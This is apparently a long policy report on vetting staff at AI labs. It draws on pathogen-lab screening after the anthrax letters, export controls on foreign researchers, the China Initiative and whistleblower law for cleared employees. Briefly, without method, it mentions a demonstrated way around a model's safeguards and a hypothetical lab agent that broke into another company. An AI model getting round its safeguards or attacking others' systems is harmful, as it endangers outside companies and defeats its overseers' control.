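How much we can learn about screening from the case depends partly on whether Ivins sent the letters. If he did, better screening might have saved five lives, but otherwise a stricter program would have removed a troubled vaccine researcher without stopping the real attacker. There is a good argument for removing him either way. The panel concluded that only his involuntary commitment to psychiatric care in July 2008 prevented a mass shooting he had threatened, though by then he was under heavy pressure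 from the investigation.

A loyalty check would probably have found nothing, because on the FBI's theory Ivins was, if anything, too attached to his own program. The list of restricted persons would not have helped much either, because its mental health category, according to the National Research Council, does not cover depression, bipolar disorder, voluntary treatment or a voluntary hospital stay. On the public record, Ivins first fell into that category when he was committed, less than three weeks before he died.

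### Why the government's advisers opposed a national program

After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a personnel reliability program like the ones for nuclear weapons. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against it.

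The board's main reason was the lack of evidence that the tests work. It listed qualities it wanted in a researcher, such as emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the board thought identifying malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. Clearance investigators can find debts and affairs, but the board found no sound way to turn such facts into a measure of risk. Martin and Mercer describe the same weakness in personnel security generally.

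NSABB also thought a national program would do harm. The best young researchers have other choices and might avoid the field, which would leave the country with fewer vaccines and treatments. Those who stayed might become isolated from other scientists, which the board feared could make an insider attack more likely. Even perfect control of the laboratories would remove only part of the danger, because most select agents occur in nature and a terrorist with some training might get one from soil or a sick animal.

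Instead, the board favored what it called a culture of responsibility. It wanted laboratory heads to know their staff well enough to notice when someone changes. It also wanted colleagues to report worrying behavior, and training to dispel the idea that this is "snitching". It expected most reports to concern a temporary difficulty, such as a divorce or a death in the family, and said researchers should be able to stop working with select agents for a while without stigma or punishment. The board also called for protection against malicious reports and a clear way for junior staff to raise concerns about a senior scientist.

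NSABB's advice has two weak points. The board took the low refusal rate as a sign that institutions already screen well, but weak screening could equally explain it. The board also wrote its advice before the behavioral panel reported, and officials had not briefed it on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation. Ivins worked in the kind of close scientific community that the board hoped would notice trouble. But his case gives little support for more psychological testing, because the warning signs were already in his records and nobody acted on them.

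### What regulators did instead

Regulators took up NSABB's proposal to sort the list by danger. *Executive Order No. 13546*, which President Obama signed in July 2010, called for security in proportion to risk and for limiting the burden on legitimate research. A federal panel then chose 13 agents, including anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, as "Tier 1", those with the greatest potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage.

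New rules in 2012 required laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess each person's suitability before giving access and to keep assessing it afterward. The FBI still runs its check, but each laboratory does the suitability assessment itself and writes its own procedures, which must include ways for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Staff get a yearly briefing on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior and must enroll in an occupational health program. Another rule limits access outside business hours to people with specific approval, which would have applied to Ivins's late nights.

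Regulators thus made part of NSABB's culture of responsibility compulsory without imposing a national set of tests. It is hard to tell how well this works. The program's refusal figures come from the FBI's check and do not show how many people the laboratories themselves turned away. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents from 2004 to 2010, before the Tier 1 rules, and none in 2024, so the new rules had very little theft to reduce.

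### The cost per paper

In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much the laws of 2001 and 2002 hindered research. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, leaving out papers the rules would not affect, such as reviews, and compared the totals with US research funding. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent. The table uses the figures Morse reports, and its last column converts them into the rise in cost per paper.

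| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The researchers estimated that select agent research became two to five times as expensive, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, an announcement from their own program. But research on *Klebsiella*, which faced no new rules, also became about 1.5 times as expensive. If whatever caused this affected anthrax and Ebola research equally, dividing by 1.5 removes its effect. Anthrax papers then became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times, a modest increase.

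Even the corrected figures reflect more than the effect of the laws. Funding rose sharply after the attacks, and a sudden increase usually yields fewer papers per dollar, partly because new projects take years to produce results. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research being done. Experiments on primates in a maximum-containment laboratory cost far more than test-tube work, and vaccine developers may need many of them. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked at the CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first select agent rules, so he had some reason to defend them, but these are fair objections. Anthrax also attracted special attention after 2001, which may be why its figure is so much worse than Ebola's.

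The study cannot separate the burden of vetting people from that of the laws' other requirements, which included secure buildings, inventories and permits for every transfer. The scientists whom Dias and her colleagues interviewed complained mostly about paperwork and slow exchanges of samples. In an earlier survey, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. The FBI's check seems to have bothered researchers less. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the check the most effective part of the rules.

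CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports that the study did not find that the laws stopped research on the two pathogens, and that the yearly number of papers on them rose. New scientists also entered the field, although many did not stay.

### What an AI lab could copy

The select agent rules cover only a short list of materials. A microbiologist who works only on harmless bacteria needs no approval, even if her office is next door to an anthrax laboratory. An AI lab could similarly require approval only for access to the weights of its most capable models, which would exempt most of its staff. NSABB's point about nature doesn't apply to unreleased weights, because they can't be collected from soil as anthrax can. Guarding the lab therefore removes more of the danger than it does for anthrax. Algorithmic secrets suit this approach less well, because a method can be simple enough for someone to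 remember.

Lists can go out of date. The paper *Trimming tiers* (2025) reports that Tier 1 has changed only twice, each time by adding an agent, and that there are no public criteria for removing one. By 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organizations held Tier 1 agents and so fell under the strictest rules. AI models go out of date much faster than pathogens do, and a lab that never removed old ones from its list would soon be vetting people to protect weights not worth stealing. A list can also miss close substitutes. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) points out that the select agent rules cover whole genomes but not shorter pieces of dangerous DNA. A rule that named only a model's weights might similarly miss a smaller model trained to imitate it.

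Peer reporting would have been useful in at least one AI case. The colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him might have refused, or told someone, if briefed on why badge sharing mattered. Reports of such conduct are fairly easy to check, but reports that a colleague seems unstable are much easier to abuse, and a manager could use them against an employee who keeps raising safety concerns.

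Pathogen laboratories also have far more accidents than thefts. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, a term that includes needle sticks and spills, though none made anyone ill. The OpenAI staff who let the cybersecurity test continue in June 2026 made a mistake of judgment too, and there is no sign that psychological or drug screening would have predicted it. Clear rules about when to stop a test would probably have helped more.

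Screening for mental illness can make the problem worse. Ivins left his off his forms, and a person who expects to lose her work if she admits to depression has a strong reason to do the same, or to avoid seeing a doctor at all. The employer then knows less than if it had never asked, and she gets no treatment. NSABB's suggestion of letting people step back without punishment is the best available answer, and it should be easier to follow at an AI lab. A virologist who gives up access to her virus may have to stop her experiments, but most AI researchers could give up the ability to copy model weights for three months and continue nearly all their work.

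## Recruitment and the foreign researchers whom vetting could exclude

A foreign scientist can pass the FBI's check for pathogen laboratories, but a US security clearance requires citizenship, with rare exceptions. Critics of clearances for AI labs argue that this requirement would shrink the talent pool, because many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and that rivals would hire the researchers whom American labs turned away. They are largely right about where researchers come from, although the usual figures do not record citizenship. It is less certain who would benefit from the researchers the labs lost.

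### What the figures count

The most common figure is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For AI papers published from US institutions between 2010 and 2021, the study listed the top 100 authors by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, which combines the two. The lists overlapped and included 217 people in total. At least 152 of them were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

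The 70% would include an American with a doctorate from Oxford, or someone who came from Taiwan in 1985 and has been a citizen for decades. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, about 74% had worked mainly at universities, and CSET thinks most of the immigrants arrived before 2010. Few of them are likely to apply to a lab now. The 100 most-cited authors are a better guide because 61 of them worked in industry. The foreign share of those 100 was almost the same, at 69%.

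MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute, used a younger sample of researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It assigned each researcher to the country of their undergraduate degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that China's share worldwide rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, the share who had graduated from Chinese universities rose from 27% in 2019 (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025) to 38% in 2022 (KrASIA, *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). By 2022, Chinese universities had educated about as many of the researchers at US institutions as American universities had.

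A researcher's degree doesn't show their citizenship either. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang finished high school in Nanjing and then studied at Berkeley, so MacroPolo's method would count him as American. A woman who graduated in Beijing in 2000 and has since become a US citizen would count as Chinese.

Few figures exist for individual companies, and the leading labs do not publish the citizenship of their research staff. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining, all of them immigrants and seven born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that the government approved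 219 people to work at Anthropic on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal 2021 and 2026. That number covers every kind of job and leaves out people with green cards or other visas. Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 US companies on a Forbes list of top AI startups had an immigrant founder, but many of those founders have probably been citizens for years.

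AI research depends on people from abroad, but nobody outside the labs knows how many of their researchers could not get a clearance. Even if half of the Chinese graduates in MacroPolo's US sample had become US citizens, a citizenship rule would exclude 19% of the whole sample, without counting anyone from India, Europe or Canada.

### Clearances and export licenses

Most of what the labs know is unclassified, so the clearance rule does not cover it, but export law can. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Letting an Indian engineer in San Francisco read a controlled file can therefore be an export to India, if the engineer is a foreign person under the regulations. That term excludes US citizens, permanent residents,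 and protected refugees and asylees.

Where the rules require a license, the company applies separately for each employee and encloses a résumé, which officials review to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Until they decide, the company has to keep the employee away from the controlled work. According to Just Security, some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China. Under a stricter set of rules for military technology, the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens.

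The two systems treat the same people quite differently:

| Researcher | Ordinary security clearance | License to see export-controlled technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US citizen born in China | Can get one | Not needed |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Cannot get one | Not needed |
| British citizen on a work visa | Cannot get one | Depends on the technology, with some exceptions |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Cannot get one | Needed for much controlled technology |

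Published research is outside the export rules, and most model output is too ordinary to fall under them. But an article in Just Security argues that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology. Suppose a Chinese researcher tests before release whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. If it can, the test may give her information that the company needed a license to show her, even if the company had never stored it in a file. Because the lab cannot always predict what the model will produce, it may have to exclude her from such tests altogether. This would affect safety teams most, since they run many of these tests.

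A lab could not adopt a citizens-only rule on its own, so the exclusion that critics fear would have to come from the government. Federal law bars most employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents, refugees and asylees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Department of Justice sued SpaceX for allegedly using export law as an excuse to turn away refugees and asylees, though it dropped the case in 2025.

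### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12

In June 2026 the government imposed a rule based on nationality. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. By Anthropic's account, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but the company understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the demonstration, considered it minor.

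Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including its foreign staff, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A few days before lifting the controls, the government authorized some use of Mythos 5 (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and users had both models back the next day. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

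The letter seems to have been about the model's safeguards, and nothing public suggests that officials suspected any employee. The foreign staff lost access because export law restricts access by nationality. Anthropic also had to shut out American customers because it did not know who its users were, but employers have records of their workers' immigration status. A lab that received the same order about staff alone could comply within hours, and only the foreign researchers would lose access. The effect on Anthropic's research is not public but was probably modest, since the order lasted 18 days and did not touch the company's other models. A permanent order covering each new model would disrupt research more.

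Before the letter, some officials had floated going further by barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. The industry pushed back, and the executive order on AI that the president signed in June did not include the idea. The companies wanted to keep their staff, but contributors to Just Security, who want more vetting at the labs, also oppose a general bar because it would send the best researchers to foreign competitors.

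Foreign staff also give the government a way to put pressure on a company. In an October filing that listed possible risks, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman reports. A researcher on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find another or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period. If her job depended on a clearance-style approval, losing the approval could also force her to leave the country.

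### What suspicion did to scientists

The China Initiative is the closest thing to a test of treating foreign-born researchers with more suspicion. The Department of Justice began it in November 2018 to fight the theft of trade secrets for China. It had some successes, including a jury's 2021 conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, for trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But prosecutors increasingly charged university scientists with failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding, rather than with theft.

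Many of those cases failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest because they had learned that he had not been required to disclose the ties in question. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a first trial ended without a verdict. *MIT Technology Review* reviewed the initiative's 77 known cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate makes the program look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of prosecutors. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that the program had created a harmful perception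 of bias.

In the winter of 2021–22, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. They published the results in *Caught in the Crossfire* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

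The survey has no earlier round to compare with, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. It also ran while the prosecutions were in the news. But a 2021 survey found something similar. Sheehan and Zhuang note that 42% of the university researchers in it who identify as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. About 9% of the other scientists in that survey felt the same, so general discontent with the government doesn't fully explain the result.

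Xie's team also measured actual departures by tracing scientists through the addresses on their papers. They counted about 900 Chinese-origin scientists who left the United States in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021, two-thirds of whom went to China. Some of the rise predates the initiative, and the pandemic and better jobs in China must account for some of the rest.

Few Chinese-origin AI researchers seem to have left the US. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 in the NeurIPS 2019 sample who were then at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 worked in China and three were elsewhere. Historically, a similar share of Chinese doctoral students, about 90%, have stayed in the US long term. The years between 2019 and 2025 included visa delays, prosecutions and searches of electronic devices at the border.

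The loss can be seen in the number of researchers who stay in China. In 2019, 37% of the NeurIPS researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees worked or studied at Chinese institutions. At the 2025 conference, nearly 70% had stayed in China, according to a count by The Economist reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The two counts may differ slightly in method, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

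Suspicion can explain only part of why more Chinese researchers now stay in China. Chinese companies now do frontier research, so an ambitious graduate no longer has to emigrate to take part. MacroPolo found the same trend among Indians, whom the China Initiative did not target. Nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but a fifth stayed in 2022. A lab that adopted strict vetting would probably not see the loss in its own staff records, because most of the people it lost would be students in Beijing or Bangalore who never applied.

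### Who hires the people a lab refuses

A researcher whom one American lab turns away can stay in the country by joining another lab with looser rules, teaching, or starting a company. One researcher gave Anthropic's statements about China as a reason for leaving, according to The Star, and went to Google DeepMind, which was a loss for Anthropic but not for the United States. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, calls the competition for AI talent "largely zero-sum" because every Chinese-born researcher who comes to the United States is one fewer for China, but that is too simple a description when only a single lab turns someone away.

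A vetting rule would protect little unless the government imposed it on every frontier lab, but then the researchers it excluded would have fewer places to go. Some would settle for less sensitive work in the United States. Others would go to foreign labs, perhaps after several years of American training.

Even a few departures can matter. The ten who went to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample tended to be strong researchers. They included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. American startups now build products on the company's Kimi models. There is no sign that anyone in the United States had refused Yang anything. The older case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, fits the critics' argument better. Qian had worked on American military projects during the Second World War, but in 1950 the US government revoked his clearance over alleged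 communist ties. He spent five years under close restrictions, left for China in 1955, and later led its missile program.

### Delay, drugs and private lives

American citizens would also drop out. The average wait for a first Top Secret clearance is eight months, which is more than a fifth of a researcher's time at a lab if she stays for three years. A lab could give her other work or temporary access in the meantime, but candidates with several offers, who are usually the ones the lab most wants, need not accept this.

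Past drug use probably deters more people than it disqualifies. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, said the bureau was struggling to hire good hackers because some of them wanted to smoke cannabis on the way to the interview. The FBI has since reduced the time applicants must have gone without cannabis from three years to one, and in 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past use was relevant but not decisive. People who have heard only that cannabis use rules out a clearance may not know this, and so may not apply.

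Other people object to the questions themselves. In 2007, 28 scientists, engineers and other staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, sued over a new background check. None of them did classified work, and some had been there for decades. The check included questions about treatment for drug use and an open-ended form inviting their references to report any adverse information. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for NASA in 2011. The questions were much milder than those for a Top Secret clearance, so the case suggests that a lab extending full vetting to its existing researchers should expect some of them to fight it, though it doesn't show how many would quit.

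The hardest loss to measure is a narrower range of opinion among staff. People who distrust the government, or who have friends in many countries, seem less likely to apply for a job that requires its approval. Slight evidence suggests that such people matter to the labs. Semafor writes that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House, including one over autonomous weapons, improved its standing with the engineers it wants to recruit. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, but only about a dozen resigned. This suggests that most people who object to such work will put up with it once they have the job. As with the Chinese-born researchers, the labs may lose more people who never apply than people who quit.

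### Many lost hires against one agent

Defenders of strict vetting reply that frontier labs are unusually well placed to impose it, because these labs pay their best researchers about as much as elite athletes earn and have models and computers that no university can match. Someone who would not fill in a 100-page form for an ordinary government job might do so to work at a frontier lab. This argument is convincing for citizens, but it doesn't help with a Chinese national whom the rules exclude however much she wants the job.

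The defenders can also point to the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which hold some of the country's most dangerous secrets but still admit many foreigners. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens some form of access in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Most of that access was for unclassified research or visits. But Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories starting in April 2025, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The laboratories show that an institution can employ foreigners near secrets, but they do so by keeping the secret work separate, whereas at an AI lab the most sensitive work is also the main research.

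The strongest reply is that one well-placed agent could do more harm than the loss of many good researchers. Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a share *p* of the people whom a rule excludes would have become harmful agents, and that excluding them prevents a share *e* of the thefts, because for the rest the foreign service finds a citizen to do the job instead. Let *D* be the damage one agent does, measured in lost hires. The rule is worth having if

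***p* × *e* × *D* > 1**

If one in a thousand foreign researchers is an agent, the share in the National Research Council's polygraph example, then excluding foreign researchers breaks even when an agent would do as much damage as losing 1,000 researchers. This assumes the foreign service can't replace excluded agents with citizens. If it can replace half of them, the break-even point rises to 2,000 researchers. If one in a hundred is an agent and none can be replaced, it is 100.

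Nobody knows *p*. It may well be higher for Chinese citizens than for other employees, since Beijing can pressure their relatives at home. *e* is surely below one. Ding and Alfozan were foreign citizens, but Ahmad Abouammo of the Twitter case was an American. A citizenship rule would have kept Klaus Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were born in New York. Applied to the whole Manhattan Project, it would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

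Assessing people individually excludes fewer good people for each spy stopped, even with a poor test. In the committee's example, an employer that rejected everyone the polygraph flagged would lose about 200 good people per spy, while one that excluded the whole group would lose nearly 1,000.

The damage an agent could do, *D*, depends mostly on what the agent can access. The theft of model weights could well do more damage than the loss of a thousand researchers, but most of a lab's employees cannot copy the weights. Preventing that theft is the best justification for a rule that keeps foreigners out of the whole company, yet the rule would mainly exclude people who could not have committed it.

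## Whistleblowing and dissent under a clearance system

Employees trusted with a lab's secrets are often the first to see it doing something dangerous or illegal. Critics of clearances worry that these employees will keep quiet if officials or managers can easily revoke their access. US law gives cleared staff some ways to report wrongdoing, but the protections have large gaps, and Congress did not write them with AI companies in mind.

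### One document and several readers

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or serious danger in one's own organization to someone who may be able to act on it. The US government tends to define it more narrowly. In a briefing for Congress, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*, DeVine (2019) quotes a definition that covers only reports made "in a lawful manner to those who can correct the wrongdoing". Under that definition, a disclosure that would otherwise be a leak could count as whistleblowing if Congress created a new channel for it.

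Leaking is disclosing information without permission, whatever the reason. Espionage is passing secrets to a foreign power. Internal dissent is disagreeing with managers or colleagues about a decision, even a legal one. A single act can fit more than one of these descriptions.

Suppose Dr. Lin, the fictional researcher who applied for a Top Secret clearance, gets it. She then learns that her lab ignored three warnings before one of its agents broke into another company. She writes a six-page timeline that contains no classified information. The last page explains how the lab trained the agent.

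Giving the timeline to her manager and arguing for stopping the tests is internal dissent, and it is also whistleblowing if the manager has the power to act. Sending it to California's attorney general is whistleblowing on almost any definition. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would protect her from a lawsuit over the page on training if she sent it in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of law. She might not meet the second condition, because running a reckless test may not violate any law.

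The hardest case is giving the timeline to a journalist, which is a leak but might also be the only way to reach the public or the companies at risk. The 2016 act does not cover disclosures to journalists, so the lab could fire Dr. Lin and sue her. Federal employees have more freedom to talk to reporters. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights to save money. The government fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower law for federal employees could protect him, which it would not have done if the information had been classified. Reality Winner, who worked for an intelligence contractor, got more than five years in prison for sending a news site one classified report about Russian hacking. If the government classified AI labs' safety findings, Dr. Lin would therefore risk prison as well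 as her job.

If she showed the timeline to a rival lab in the hope of getting a job, it would probably be trade secret theft because of the page on training, and also economic espionage if she meant to benefit a foreign government. The wrongdoing described on the other five pages would not excuse this, since a rival has no power to correct it.

She could also resign and explain why in general terms without showing anyone the document, though the public would have to take her word for it. This sometimes works. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026.

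### How a clearance can silence people

One argument is that clearances discourage reporting because a cleared employee needs access to keep her job, and officials can withdraw it with little outside review. Under *Egan*, courts rarely examine the officials' reasons. The employees with the most access have the most to lose, yet their warnings would be the most valuable because they usually see the most serious risks first.

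Dr. Lin would be easy to silence. An official who wanted to be rid of her could reopen the questions about her parents and her cannabis use, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer's old associations. She knows what is in her file, so this possibility can keep her quiet without anyone threatening her.

Something similar happened to Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps. In 2007 he told members of Congress and the press that the Corps had been slow to send mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq, where roadside bombs were killing Marines. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that Marine officials had failed to act on an urgent 2005 request for the vehicles. In 2010 the Corps suspended Gayl's clearance and put him on leave, citing among other things his use of a flash drive in a secure computer. It then moved to suspend him without pay. In 2011 the Office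 of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, persuaded the Merit Systems Protection Board to halt the unpaid suspension. Gayl went back to work, and the two sides settled in 2014.

The flash drive makes the case hard to judge. Using one may have broken the security rules, and an agency can't ignore a violation just because the employee has criticized it. But Gayl had spent three years embarrassing the people who controlled his access. The board could help him because he was an ordinary federal employee and the unpaid suspension was a personnel action. Under *Egan*, the board could not have ruled on whether he deserved his clearance.

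Nobody has measured how many cleared employees stay silent out of fear. In a 2010 survey by the same board, about a third of the federal employees who were identified as the source of a report said they then experienced reprisals or threats. These are self-reports, and most of these employees probably did not do classified work. Still, a colleague deciding whether to speak up would see the same apparent reprisals.

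The government can also use clearances to put pressure on an employer. Chris Krebs ran the federal cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and publicly contradicted President Trump's claims that it was stolen. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to suspend the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne, the security company where he worked, pending a review of whether those people should have access. Nobody had accused the other employees of anything. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the order without involving the company.

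SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. A lab whose whole research staff needed clearances would have to stop most of its research if the government suspended them. Its managers would therefore have good reason to keep employees from annoying the government, even when they privately agreed with those employees.

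### What the law offers cleared staff

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) explains in a legislative history that the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a procedure for reporting complaints but no protection against reprisals. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to report a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has another seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or distorts the complaint, the employee may go directly to the committees, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow the head's instructions for protecting classified material.

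An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting one of these. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count. If an analyst believed her agency was relying on an unsafe AI system, her superiors might call her concern a difference of opinion about policy.

The procedure broke down in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The Department of Justice advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, partly because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress. A later law gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide whether a complaint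 is urgent.

In 2012, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19, which bars agencies from punishing someone for a protected disclosure, including by taking away her clearance. If the inspector general finds a reprisal, the head of the agency must "carefully consider" the recommended remedy but may reject it. An employee who has exhausted the agency's process can ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review, but the agency may also reject the panel's recommendation.

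Congress put most of this into law in 2014. DeVine notes that employees still can't sue over a clearance decision under that law, and that an agency wins if it shows it would probably have acted the same way without the disclosure. Against an ordinary federal whistleblower, an agency has to meet the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. The lower standard makes it easier for an agency to defend its decision by citing a security violation, such as misuse of a flash drive.

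Employees of intelligence contractors had no specific protection against losing their jobs for whistleblowing until January 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor, has said the official channels offered no protection to people in his position. He was largely right about reprisals in 2013, although the 1998 act did let contractors file complaints.

A separate statute covers people who work for other federal contractors. They may report gross mismanagement of a contract, waste, violations of law connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, an inspector general, the Department of Justice, the officials who oversee the contract, or managers at their own company who can investigate. Many AI labs now have federal contracts, so their employees might be able to report a commercial model as a danger to public health or safety,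 but that is far from certain.

Congress is close to strengthening these rules. According to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, both chambers passed versions of a bill in 2026 that would protect contractors' employees who refuse to break the law and make clear that federal officials may not ask a contractor to retaliate against someone. That would help an employee whose agency pressured her lab to dismiss her, but the House version leaves out intelligence contractors. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the House debated the Senate's bill on November 30 and seemed to approve it by voice, but the chair postponed the vote after a member pointed out that too few representatives were present.

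### From exit agreements to AI whistleblower laws

The best-known attempt to silence AI researchers relied on exit agreements rather than security clearances. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI apologized, let people keep their stock and released former employees from the promise.

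In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize them, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Most controversially, they asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after the other channels had failed. An employee would have to decide for herself when that had happened. The signers accepted that people should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

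Legislators took up parts of this. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. The European Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool for violations of the EU's AI Act in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower protections have applied to such reports since August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The table compares the three. Its last row draws partly on *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by two groups that support the bill.

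| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act |
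| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of something through work | Violations of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in some cases |
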